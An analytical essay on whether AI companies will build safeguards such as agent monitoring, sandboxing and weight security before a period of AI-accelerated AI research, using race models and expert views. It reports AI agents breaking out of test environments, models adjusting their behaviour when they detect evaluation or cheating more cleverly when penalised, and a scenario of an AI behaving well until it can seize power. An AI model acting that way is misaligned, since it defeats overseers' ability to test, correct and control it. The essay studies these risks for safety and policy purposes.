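# Will safety features be built before "crunch time"? Incentives, timing and evidence

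## What a safety feature is and what "crunch time" means

A safety feature is a device, program or standing procedure meant to prevent or limit harm from a technology. Examples include seat belts and the sea wall in front of a nuclear power plant. Safety features cost money or reduce speed or performance, and the developer who accepts these drawbacks is often not the person an accident would hurt. Some developers have still added safety features early, while others waited for a disaster or a law.

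Timing matters more than usual in AI. Many people who study AI expect a period, which they call crunch time, when AI systems greatly speed up the work of building better AI systems. They expect that people will still be able to change the outcome then, but may find mistakes hard to undo. If AI companies will have good safety features working by crunch time without outside pressure, governments and donors can spend their effort elsewhere. If the companies will pay for these features only during or after crunch time, someone else has to act beforehand. A forecast either way depends on what counts as having a safety feature and when crunch time starts.

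### Safety features around an AI model

The safety features that surround an AI model are called safeguards. A misuse filter, for example, reads users' requests and the model's answers, and blocks content such as help with making a pathogen. Some filters use probes, which read the model's internal states instead of its text. Rob Wiblin, interviewing the researcher Ajeya Cotra on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said it was fairly standard practice to use probes to monitor and shut down dangerous conversations.

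Other safeguards cover internal use, which means running a model inside the company that made it, in training, tests or everyday work, before a public release or without one. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, can do damage there that customers never see. The *Risk Report* published in August 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes automated monitors that check agents' activity afterwards. It also describes measures that block an action before it happens: isolating the agent in a closed-off computing environment (a sandbox), using classifiers to stop certain actions, and reviewing changes to code. Anthropic puts protecting model weights in the same category. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, so a thief who copies them has the model. A developer also needs to be able to stop a training run or agents at work fast enough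 for it to matter.

A company that says it "has" such a safeguard may mean that the safeguard has been invented, built, switched on everywhere or shown to work. For example, a research paper is enough to establish the idea of agent monitoring, in which one model reads another's actions and raises an alarm. Building it means writing a program that runs on the company's own systems at a cost the company will accept. Switching it on everywhere means also covering training runs, evaluations and teams' newest experiments. The AI agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 showed that a safeguard that exists on paper can fail completely at this stage. Showing that monitoring works requires someone to try to get harmful actions past it. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, has done this kind of testing ("red-teaming") on the internal agent monitoring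 of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

A safety feature may be invented, built, switched on everywhere a company needs it, or shown to work, and years can separate one stage from the next. Outsiders can see less of each successive stage. A company's announcement usually establishes only that the feature exists, so outsiders need figures to learn how much it covers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing some such figures, including a measure of how well a company oversees its agents' actions and can intervene in them. Anthropic gave a snapshot of its own numbers and said it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor them.

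Lead time is the time from the decision to build a safety feature until it works in actual use, so it includes every stage after the invention. A retrofit, a safety feature added to something already built or in use, has to go through the same stages while the technology keeps running.

### Two definitions of crunch time

The wider definition comes from Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy in 2024 and has since joined METR. In the 80,000 Hours interview, she described a window in which AI systems can transform AI research, including safety research, but are not yet uncontrollably powerful. Progress that would otherwise take years or decades might fit into a year or two, or even six months. She thought that, by default, there might be about twelve months between the start of the window and a superintelligence that could easily take over the world.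 She hopes people will use that time to shift AI labour from making AI more capable to protecting against the next generation of systems. The AI could help to align its successors, find and patch software holes before attackers do, and prepare defences against new pathogens.

Cotra acknowledged that this requires people to notice the window as they approach it, and that the window must last at least six months or so. If a system went from useful to wildly superhuman within days or weeks, nobody would have time to respond. AI at that time must also be good at something besides AI research, because a system that could only make its successors learn faster would bring the danger closer without helping anyone deal with it.

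Some safety features will therefore arrive during crunch time even if all goes well, built with the help of the same AI that makes them necessary. Cotra said the public safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all contain some version of this. But a company can't safely rely on AI labour until it has some way of checking it, so that way of checking has to exist when crunch time starts.

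Some technical safety researchers use the phrase more narrowly. Their "early crunch time" begins when a company has trained the first model that could cause a catastrophe if its developer were careless, and ends when the company starts using that model internally. During this period, the company can for the first time test its safeguards on the system they are meant for, but each day of testing delays revenue and may let a rival get ahead.

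The two windows can cover different periods. Cotra's requires AI to be working inside the company, because that work speeds up the research, whereas the narrower window ends as soon as the dangerous model starts such work. Monitoring of internal use that starts halfway through Cotra's window could still do much good, but it would be late by the narrower definition. Cotra's definition is better for comparisons with other industries because it describes a period of acute risk rather than a single company's decision about a single model.

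Perhaps nobody can identify when crunch time begins, though both definitions assume that somebody could. A company may add and swap parts in a system of several models and tools until the system becomes dangerous, and find this out some time later. It may never train one model that is clearly the first dangerous one. The available measures also give little warning. Cotra observed that AI systems get perfect scores on one set of benchmarks (standard tests) after another, but nobody can say that a perfect score means danger. She thinks the clearest sign is that a company is making discoveries faster than before, which she called a very late signal.

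Anthropic has conceded much of this about itself. In the first papers for its stock market listing, on October 26, 2026, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration of its development until after the fact. A week later it added that this had already happened. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the changes between versions. These admissions are good evidence for the objection, because no outsider has a better view of Anthropic's research than Anthropic does.

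### Whether the period has begun

The best public evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. Its staff reviewed internal data on model performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

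METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, gives a central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The uncertainty is wide, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The main measurement used an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on that index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to METR's figures as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

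It is harder to say how much of this is due to AI. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, with other causes more important in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists the main weaknesses. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers, so readers have to take much of the case on trust.

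A doubling sounds modest until one asks what it takes. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, did the sum. In her model, capability is the product of training compute and of "compute multipliers", the improvements in method that get more out of the same compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all of the extra growth. Suppose that each factor used to supply half: then doubling the total means tripling the pace at which methods improve. Cotra allowed for two to three times. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments, and if the two matter equally, then

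discoveries ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

With experiment compute held fixed, a two- to threefold gain requires four to nine times the labour. The easy discoveries also run out sooner, so she estimated that the gain needed by now is perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelvefold.

That agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because Cotra called her figure very uncertain and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their own work. METR (2026) had made the latter point in May about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It had also criticised the company for overlooking the chance that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it.

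By the summer Anthropic's policy covered that case with a capability threshold, a level of AI ability at which a company has said it will require stronger safeguards. Either of two conditions meets the threshold for automated research. The first is that a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is that Anthropic may "observe or expect" two years' worth of progress in one, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration. Zinner points out that the word "expect" matters because benchmark results lag behind the research that produced them.

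On November 10 Anthropic declared the threshold met. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public, bases the decision on "what we expect from future models" and on the overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. It doesn't specify which future models, how much acceleration, or when. A day earlier Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model, while the later one is about where the research is heading.

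Researchers still disagree about when Anthropic crossed the threshold. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR calculated from the private version that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold, though most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed it by early November.

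By Cotra's definition, crunch time has probably begun at Anthropic or is very close. AI is speeding up the research by an amount that matters even near the lower end of METR's range, and people still have control. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. On the narrower definition, whether crunch time has begun depends on which model one calls dangerous, and the doubt about whether its start will be visible matters most here. On either definition, a safeguard that Anthropic had not begun to build by November 2026 is unlikely to be ready before crunch time begins.

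### What past cases can contribute

Nobody has been through an AI crunch time to the end, so the remaining evidence is how people handled other dangers. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of smarter-than-human AI, asked Jonah Sinick to look for past events that resembled the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* lists six features these events might share with AGI. The threat may arrive at a hard-to-predict time, when the world has very limited experience with it. A good outcome may require difficult global coordination and much careful work in advance. Policy-makers have strong personal incentives to solve the problem. Finally, a bad outcome would be a global disaster, and a good one would benefit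 people everywhere.

Few cases passed. Climate change fell short mainly because its worst harms are expected to fall on poor people in poor countries, which gives policy-makers less personal reason to act. Damage from solar storms looked too small, at no more than $1.5 trillion over fifty years, compared with the roughly $13 trillion Americans lost in the 2008 financial crisis. Smallpox fell short because it had existed for millennia before anyone tried to eradicate it. The financial crisis came closest, and Sinick thought it a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will deal well with AI. Powerful people had good reason to prevent it, yet some dismissed warnings about excessive borrowing, and no agency was responsible for some of the risks.

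That verdict rested on one book by the economist Alan Blinder. For ozone-depleting chemicals, Sinick summarised the first hundred pages of another book. MIRI called several of the investigations very shallow and said it could draw no confident conclusions, so the list of similarities has held up better than the findings.

Even the list needs changing for a forecast about developers. MIRI was asking about governments, and it treated a strong personal incentive as a mark of a good comparison. With companies the incentive is the very thing in doubt, so it's useful to have cases where the developer had every reason to act and others where it had almost none. No single case will match AI on everything. A car maker had decades to fit a safety feature to a familiar machine, and engineers at a blown-out oil well had weeks to improvise one. What they can show is which circumstances went with early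 action and which with delay, provided that the same questions go to each:

1. Who would pay? The safety cost may fall on the developer, its customers or the state, and may consist of lost speed as much as money.
2. Who would be harmed? External harm, which falls on people other than the developer and its customers and for which the developer does not pay, gives it the least reason to act.
3. What warning was there? A warning sign is an event or finding that shows decision-makers a danger before its worst form arrives. It matters who saw it and whether they could act on it.
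4. How long did the work take, from the decision until the feature worked in actual use?
5. What set it off: foresight, a small accident, a large one, a law, a lawsuit, a rival?
6. Did it work? A feature may have been on the shelf, or fitted and switched off, when the accident came. Where no accident came, someone still has to show that the feature was the reason.

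## The argument that developers will build safety features in time

MIRI's search for past cases began with a question that Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, asked online in 2013: could the world's leading decision-makers handle the arrival of human-level AI without special efforts by people worried about it? He also wrote out a case for answering yes, an "argument for hope" that goes roughly like this:

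1. If visible signals (warning signs) come before human-level AI, decision-makers will probably take safety measures.
2. Visible signals will probably come.
3. So decision-makers will probably take safety measures.
4. If they do, they will handle the arrival of AI well.

Muehlhauser credited the basic structure to Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, and noted that Shulman did not necessarily endorse the details. Muehlhauser didn't endorse the argument himself. He called it rough and not deductively valid as stated, and in a follow-up, *Elites and AI*, he answered his own question with "probably not". He doubted each premise. He wrote that decision-makers often fail to act despite plenty of warning, put the chance that no visible signals would come at more than 10%, and expected the measures to fall short.

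The argument includes no dates, and a forecast about crunch time needs them. A company could see the signals, respond and build a safety feature that works, but finish a year too late. The signals have to come early enough for the company to build whatever it chooses before crunch time.

### The three premises

The case for expecting warning signs was that AI performance had mostly improved smoothly in vision, speech, games and robotics, and that new ideas usually took years of tweaking to pay off. Tests that compare AI with people would also attract more attention as the gap closed.

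Events since then have favoured the optimists on this point. The 2013 argument depended on people being able to chart AI's ability to improve itself, and METR's study of Anthropic did a version of that while people were still in control. Signs of AI's progress also change minds inside the companies. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that the company used to ask its researchers what had changed their views on safety. With about one exception, they named an improvement in AI's abilities, such as GPT-4.

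It is less clear how much time a warning sign leaves. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) point to the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Go has fixed rules and an exact score, so the example probably overstates how fast AI will overtake people at messier work. But the comparison is fairer for the parts of AI research whose results a computer can check.

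As evidence that decision-makers would respond, proponents cited effective measures against asteroids and the large sums spent on climate change. Muehlhauser's counterexamples included the 2008 financial crisis and the Iraq War. The cases Sinick looked at for MIRI are also mixed. Governments may have dealt with ozone-depleting chemicals surprisingly fast. But leaders made many poor decisions before and during the Cuban missile crisis, despite strong personal reasons to avoid nuclear war. Sinick thought this counted against them even if the chance of all-out war was only about 1%, though he called that a guess.

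The best reply to Muehlhauser's doubt appeals to self-interest. Unlike climate change, an AI catastrophe could kill the people who caused it. Anna Salamon, a MIRI researcher quoted in *Elites and AI*, argued that somebody would have benefited if Germany had built the atomic bomb first and won the war, but nobody would benefit if AI killed everyone. This argument only persuades people who already think the danger is large. Sinick observed that someone who thinks the danger is small may agree that somebody should deal with it but leave the job to others. The argument also has little bearing on smaller disasters, where competition and harm that falls on others give a developer reasons to hold back on safety.

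The argument that the measures would suffice relied partly on early AI systems helping to make later ones safe. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offered a fuller explanation at about the same time. He argued that before developers face a hard control problem with high stakes, they will have faced a slightly easier one with slightly lower stakes. In his view, when developers' control over AI is poor, improving it becomes as valuable to them as making the AI more capable, so they spend more on it.

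One of Muehlhauser's readers objected that rewards, punishments, trade and laws may control AI at or below the human level but fail on anything much smarter. The early success of these methods could then make people complacent. The argument that developers will build safety features in time has a related weakness, because it assumes they can tell when their control is poor. A developer that can't tell has no reason to spend more on control.

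### What the premises add up to

Three likely steps can lead to a conclusion that is not very likely. Suppose that warning signs have a 0.9 chance of coming first, which is about the most Muehlhauser's doubt allows. Suppose also that developers have a 0.8 chance of acting if the signs come, and that what they build has a 0.7 chance of being good enough if they act. Then

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50.

The last two figures are illustrative, but being 90% sure of the conclusion requires about 97% confidence in each step.

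The probability of each step has to be conditional on the steps before it. Developers who respond promptly to warnings are probably also the ones who respond well, so estimating each step separately and multiplying the results will make the argument look weaker than it is.

The product is also only the chance that things go well by this route. AI might be easy to control, or a company might build good safety features without waiting for a sign. If half of the remaining cases ended well for such reasons, the overall chance of a good outcome would be about 75%. Someone can therefore be optimistic about AI and still think it quite unlikely that developers will act early.

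### Fixing problems as they appear

In 2019 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, interviewed five people who were relatively optimistic that developers would make advanced AI safely. They were Christiano, Shah (then a doctoral student at Berkeley), the AI researcher Adam Gleave, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Ernest Davis. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal 2020) reports that all five seemed to expect AI to advance without a sudden jump.

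Shah was hopeful mainly because he expected AI to progress gradually. He imagined systems becoming two, then three, then four times as capable as a human, with no sudden jump to ten thousand times. Researchers could then learn from small failures before systems were able to fail in ways that end humanity. Gleave thought many researchers cared about harm but believed it was too early to work on it, and that hundreds of times more people would join in as the problem got closer. Hanson wanted perhaps a hundred people to keep watch in the meantime, because he thought effort would achieve more once there was a concrete design to work on.

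These reasons to expect a good outcome are also reasons to expect most of the work to come late. Gleave thought the field had become almost obsessed with flashy results, and he doubted that it would put much effort into safe, reliable systems until it faced strong commercial or outside pressure. He did not expect it to solve all the safety problems as far in advance as he would like.

The optimists also assumed that developers would fix the cause of a failure. Bergal had the impression that MIRI's researchers instead expected people to patch the symptom and put the system back into use. She noticed that much of the optimism rested on social claims like this one, which economists or sociologists might judge better than technical researchers. Shah and Christiano said that learning how institutions had handled comparable problems could change their minds.

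Before taking other researchers' opinions into account, Shah made an "extremely rough" guess in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* that there was a 90% chance advanced AI "will not cause human extinction by adversarially optimizing against humans". By adversarial optimization he meant an AI pursuing one goal while people want another, so that the two come into conflict. The guess assumed no additional intervention by "longtermists", people who give great weight to the far future, but Shah counted on ordinary AI researchers to fix the problems they met. The interviews became known for this number, which people often quote as the broader claim that AI has a 90% chance of being safe by default.

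Shah's estimate did not cover other bad outcomes, such as AI corrupting human values or freezing them in place without killing anyone. He said so in reply to a question from the cryptographer Wei Dai, in the online discussion that followed Bergal's summary. He also warned against taking the number too seriously, since on another day he might have said 80% or 95%.

Shah's reasoning also depended heavily on gradual progress. If AI made a sudden jump, he put the chance of disaster at around 70%, though with much less confidence. Taken at face value, that figure and his 10% chance of extinction imply that he thought a jump was at most about 14% likely, because 0.14 × 0.7 is about 10%. Someone who thinks a jump is more likely can accept the rest of his reasoning and still put the chance of avoiding extinction well below 90%.

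### Shah's view in 2026

Shah was working on the problem at Google, a leading AI company, when 80,000 Hours published a new interview with him in June 2026. He spoke for himself, not for Google. According to Wiblin, they recorded it on December 4, 2025, so it predates METR's study and the break-outs of 2026.

Shah still thought it plausible but unlikely that AI would turn catastrophically against people. He told 80,000 Hours that he had seen no compelling argument that this happens by default. Developers train AI by rewarding it on tasks that last perhaps a week or a month at most. He expected this to teach a model to cheat for a good score within that time, whereas a plan to take over the world needs much longer-range ambitions. He gave little weight to the good behaviour of current models because his original worry was about supervising AI whose reasoning people can't follow, and he didn't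 think such systems existed yet.

His optimism therefore rests largely on correcting problems along the way. Google DeepMind tries to foresee what might go wrong over the next three months to five years and to be ready for it. If it isn't ready, Shah said, it might slow down, pause or talk to governments. It does not try to solve every problem of superintelligence now, which he thought nobody could do. This approach is close to putting the 2013 argument into practice.

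He also saw little need to prepare for using AI labour in safety research. He argued that this research looks much like the work of making AI more capable, so the same AI should speed up both, as long as the company is willing to shift computing power to safety (the researcher Michael Dickens doubts that companies will do this). He was less hopeful about governance, which takes different skills and depends on officials who may not want to use AI.

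Shah's account of daily work at the company fits less well with his optimism. A Gemini model has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, including speed, following instructions and speaking many languages. A change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly make the model worse at any of the others, so the company can make only a few safety changes at a time, though it can adjust filters outside the model more easily. Shah advised outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic rather than as enemies. He said the companies do care, but everyone is busy. His own team mostly knows what it wants to do, but has difficulty getting it into the product.

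Shah observed this as an employee, and he had no obvious reason to make his employer look slow. If he is right, even a well-meaning developer will build up a backlog of unfixed problems, and the backlog will grow fastest when AI research speeds up and problems appear more quickly. The plan to fix problems as they appear most needs to work during that period.

Shah said in the interview that AI progress still looked roughly linear to him, but eleven months later METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had about doubled in speed. He also expected the first automated AI researchers to be expensive and inefficient, so that years would pass between their arrival and a full intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. He could still be right about that, and it would give developers much more time.

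### Whether AI spreads too slowly for a crunch

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that there will be a crunch time at all. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they distinguish the invention of AI methods from the building of products and from the slow adoption of those products by people and organisations. Methods can improve very fast, but they expect the effects on the world to take decades. Factories, for example, took nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station to benefit much from electricity, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it.

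They expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was using the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because engineers had to keep each round of road testing safe before they could expand it. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, could teach itself chess in hours because its losses harmed no one.

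If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, developers have plenty of time to build safety features. They argue that the risks come mainly from deploying AI, so a laboratory breakthrough is not itself an emergency. Regulators and cautious customers would hold each product back until it had suitable safety features, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medical devices.

Some of their own examples don't fit this argument. Hospitals were already using the sepsis tool when its faults came out. Regulators brought in new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply, after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. In both cases people learned from a failure they could survive, so these examples are reassuring only if every failure is survivable.

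Internal use is a more serious difficulty. An AI company that gives its newest model to its own researchers needs no regulator's approval and has no customers to win over, and crunch time, as Cotra defines it, depends on this use. Shah thinks a model with bad aims could more easily cause trouble inside the company, where it has many permissions, than outside, where it can't reach its own weights. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strong for hospitals and courts but much weaker for AI companies' use of their own models.

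### Failures that stay hidden or come too late

Developers can fix only the problems they find. In the hardest case, which Shah himself described to 80,000 Hours, an AI knows roughly when it will be strong enough to seize power and behaves well until then. The company's methods would have to work both before and after that point, but it could safely test them only before. He thought this was manageable because researchers can study the underlying difficulties, such as supervising AI and understanding its internal workings, well beforehand.

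He also said that a model's dispositions can change sharply from one version to the next even while its abilities grow smoothly, because small changes late in training can have large effects. So failures may not grow gradually from small to large even if abilities do, and the 2019 optimists' argument depended on both growing gradually.

There is already some evidence that AI can hide its faults. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano, in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, said AI systems can become aware of a test and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of the lectures, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating. A company would then see its measured rate of cheating fall and might reasonably conclude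 that it had fixed the problem, like the thermostat in Christiano's analogy if its thermometer were faulty.

Christiano, who had supplied much of the case for correction by incentives, later became more pessimistic. In 2019 he estimated that the risk from AI reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and said that more powerful systems might give him reason to revise this. By November 2026 he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the chance of AI taking over within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence in the same period if nobody slowed down. The 2019 and 2026 figures measure different things, but the later one is far more pessimistic because it covers a single year rather than the whole future. Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but spoke as a private citizen, also thought that the companies' risk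 assessment was probably not mature enough to notice things going wrong and respond.

Geoffrey Irving, whose nonprofit Resolution works on neglected approaches to AI safety, is less pessimistic about the companies' plans. According to Reed, he thinks that they could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will, and he expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. If he is right about the shift, a good record before it gives little assurance about what happens afterward.

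Even a failure that everyone sees may come too late. *Elites and AI* quotes Wei Dai, who imagined AI's abilities improving steadily, along with apparent progress in controlling it, until some system became intelligent enough to break free. Leaders might then scramble to slow AI down and look for better methods of control, probably too late to make a difference.

Christiano gave Patel a reason such a scramble could fail. If a company had built very powerful AI and wanted to hold it back, thieves might steal the model, or the techniques for making it, and carry on while the company waited. A developer that wants to be able to stop during crunch time therefore has to secure its weights and research secrets before it has any reason to stop.

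## What developers gain and lose by paying for safety

A developer has a selfish reason to secure its weights or monitor its agents if a disaster would cost it more than the work does. The strength of this incentive depends on how much of the harm would fall on the developer, and a simple model shows the gap between that share and the total harm.

### How much safety a developer would buy

Suppose that the chance of a disaster without safety features is p₀, and that spending s on them cuts the chance to p₀e^(−ks). Each extra dollar then removes the same fraction of whatever risk remains, and k measures how well the money works. If a disaster would cost the developer L, its total expected cost is

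s + p₀e^(−ks)L.

The developer keeps spending until one more dollar saves it exactly one dollar of expected loss. That happens at

s* = ln(k·p₀·L)/k.

As an illustration, suppose money is measured in units of $100 million, k is 0.5 and p₀ is 0.1. A developer that stands to lose $20 billion (L = 200) will spend about $460 million, which leaves a 1% risk. If the disaster would cost society $2 trillion (L = 20,000), the right amount to spend is about $1.38 billion, which leaves a 0.01% risk.

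The developer pays a third of what society would want, which leaves a hundred times as much risk as the full amount would. Spending the other $920 million would have cut society's expected loss from $20 billion to $200 million.

The risk that remains at the developer's preferred spending is 1/(kL), which doesn't depend on p₀, the initial chance of disaster. A self-interested developer with a more dangerous technology therefore spends more, until it has brought the risk down to the same 1%. But the developer can only act on the p₀ it believes in. If it thinks p₀ is 1% or less, it spends nothing, and if the true value is 10%, the risk stays at 10%. Like Muehlhauser's argument for hope, the model includes no dates.

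### Racing to be first

Safety features also take time, which matters more to a developer that has rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works properly. If it doesn't, there is a disaster, which is equally bad for every team. The teams' "enmity", e, is how much they mind a rival succeeding, from 0 (they don't care who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

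If no team knows any team's ability, including its own, each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. But it also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of μ/(en), or at complete safety if that exceeds 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win if it is careful, so it has less to lose by lowering its safety level.

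With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of teams' abilities adds to the danger because teams can use it to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks. When abilities are public, the strongest team needs only enough of an advantage to stop the runner-up from competing, so it can keep its safety precautions if its lead is large but drops nearly all of them if its lead is small.

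The effect of adding teams can reverse even within this model. If ability matters far more than cutting corners (μ = 10) and teams know only their own ability, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. In the table's example, halving it cuts the risk with five uninformed teams from 60% to 20%.

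*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants in a race game were more inclined to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and that they responded to their opponent's last move. A game is a weak guide to what a company's board would do with billions of dollars at stake, but the result suggests that taste for risk doesn't fully explain unsafe choices.

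Developers' incentive to take precautions also depends on how close the prize is. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) compared teams that always take precautions, teams that never do, and teams that start out safe and then copy their rival's last move. When the prize is many steps away, copying helps to sustain safe behaviour. When it is close, careless teams win it before retaliation can hurt them. If carelessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast, everyone would be better off with precautions once the chance of disaster from carelessness exceeds 33%, but careful teams prevail only once it exceeds 78%. Adding more teams widens this gap. These results are discouraging for safety during crunch time, because that is when the prize will look closest.

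Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated the length and danger of a race through a period much like crunch time, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. As in the spending model, danger falls exponentially with safety knowledge. In the model, three labs racing at full speed finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The chance is 53% with two labs and 81% with four. A common rule that served the labs' joint interest would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%.

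These figures describe a hypothetical scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose a strength of competition that would make the labs race at the assumed speed. The common rule would also nearly halt capability research, cutting it to 0.06% of computing power. If the rule could delay the labs by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 47%.

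Gan's more useful results show what happens when only one lab slows down, or when every lab must do more safety research. If one of the three labs adopts the slow pace alone, its rivals cut the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule achieves. If every lab instead has to raise its share for safety research from 5% to 25%, the labs respond by racing faster. The added risk offsets part of the benefit, but the chance of catastrophe still falls to 54%.

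Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) concluded in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that above a critical number of firms, each one keeps racing even though it expects AGI to do more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a firm that drops out suffers the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This would explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster and ask for regulation while investing billions in going faster. A rule that binds every firm lets each one be careful without falling behind.

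### When rivals hold each other back

Racing is not the only possible outcome among selfish firms. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, gave two firms the chance to change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of their top speed. A disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and it would end both firms' profits. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. There are three cases:

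- If the danger from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, racing regardless is no longer stable, and the firms can keep to the pace of safety research.
- Between those values either outcome is stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other.

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research at half of top speed, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, which makes restraint easier. Safety research is more valuable here than in Gan's model because it can lead firms to stop racing altogether.

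Knowing about rivals also helps in this model. If firms can hide new models for a while before deploying them, a firm that cheats can build up a lead before the other notices, and restraint may then collapse in the middle range of danger. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their safety level once, so information can only help them decide how much to gamble, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see. AI companies are more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, since they make new decisions every month, but they see much less of one another's internal models than restraint would require.

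*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* models states racing for a dangerous military technology and takes a middle position. Rivals who learn each other's abilities compete less if they find they are far apart and more if they find they are close. On balance, public knowledge of these abilities is safer than private knowledge, unless a small lead nearly decides the race. Many people at AI companies think a small lead could be that decisive once AI speeds up AI research.

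A firm may also prefer to let a rival release first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release an AI product now or test it first. An early release wins market share, so both may release too soon. But if the products are similar, one firm's release reveals whether the other's product is safe, so each would like to wait and learn from its rival's accident. As the danger rises, the outcome moves from premature release to too much waiting, and then to neither firm releasing. These results assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does any more harm, which is reasonable for a faulty chatbot but a poor assumption for an AI system that copies itself to computers the firm doesn't control.

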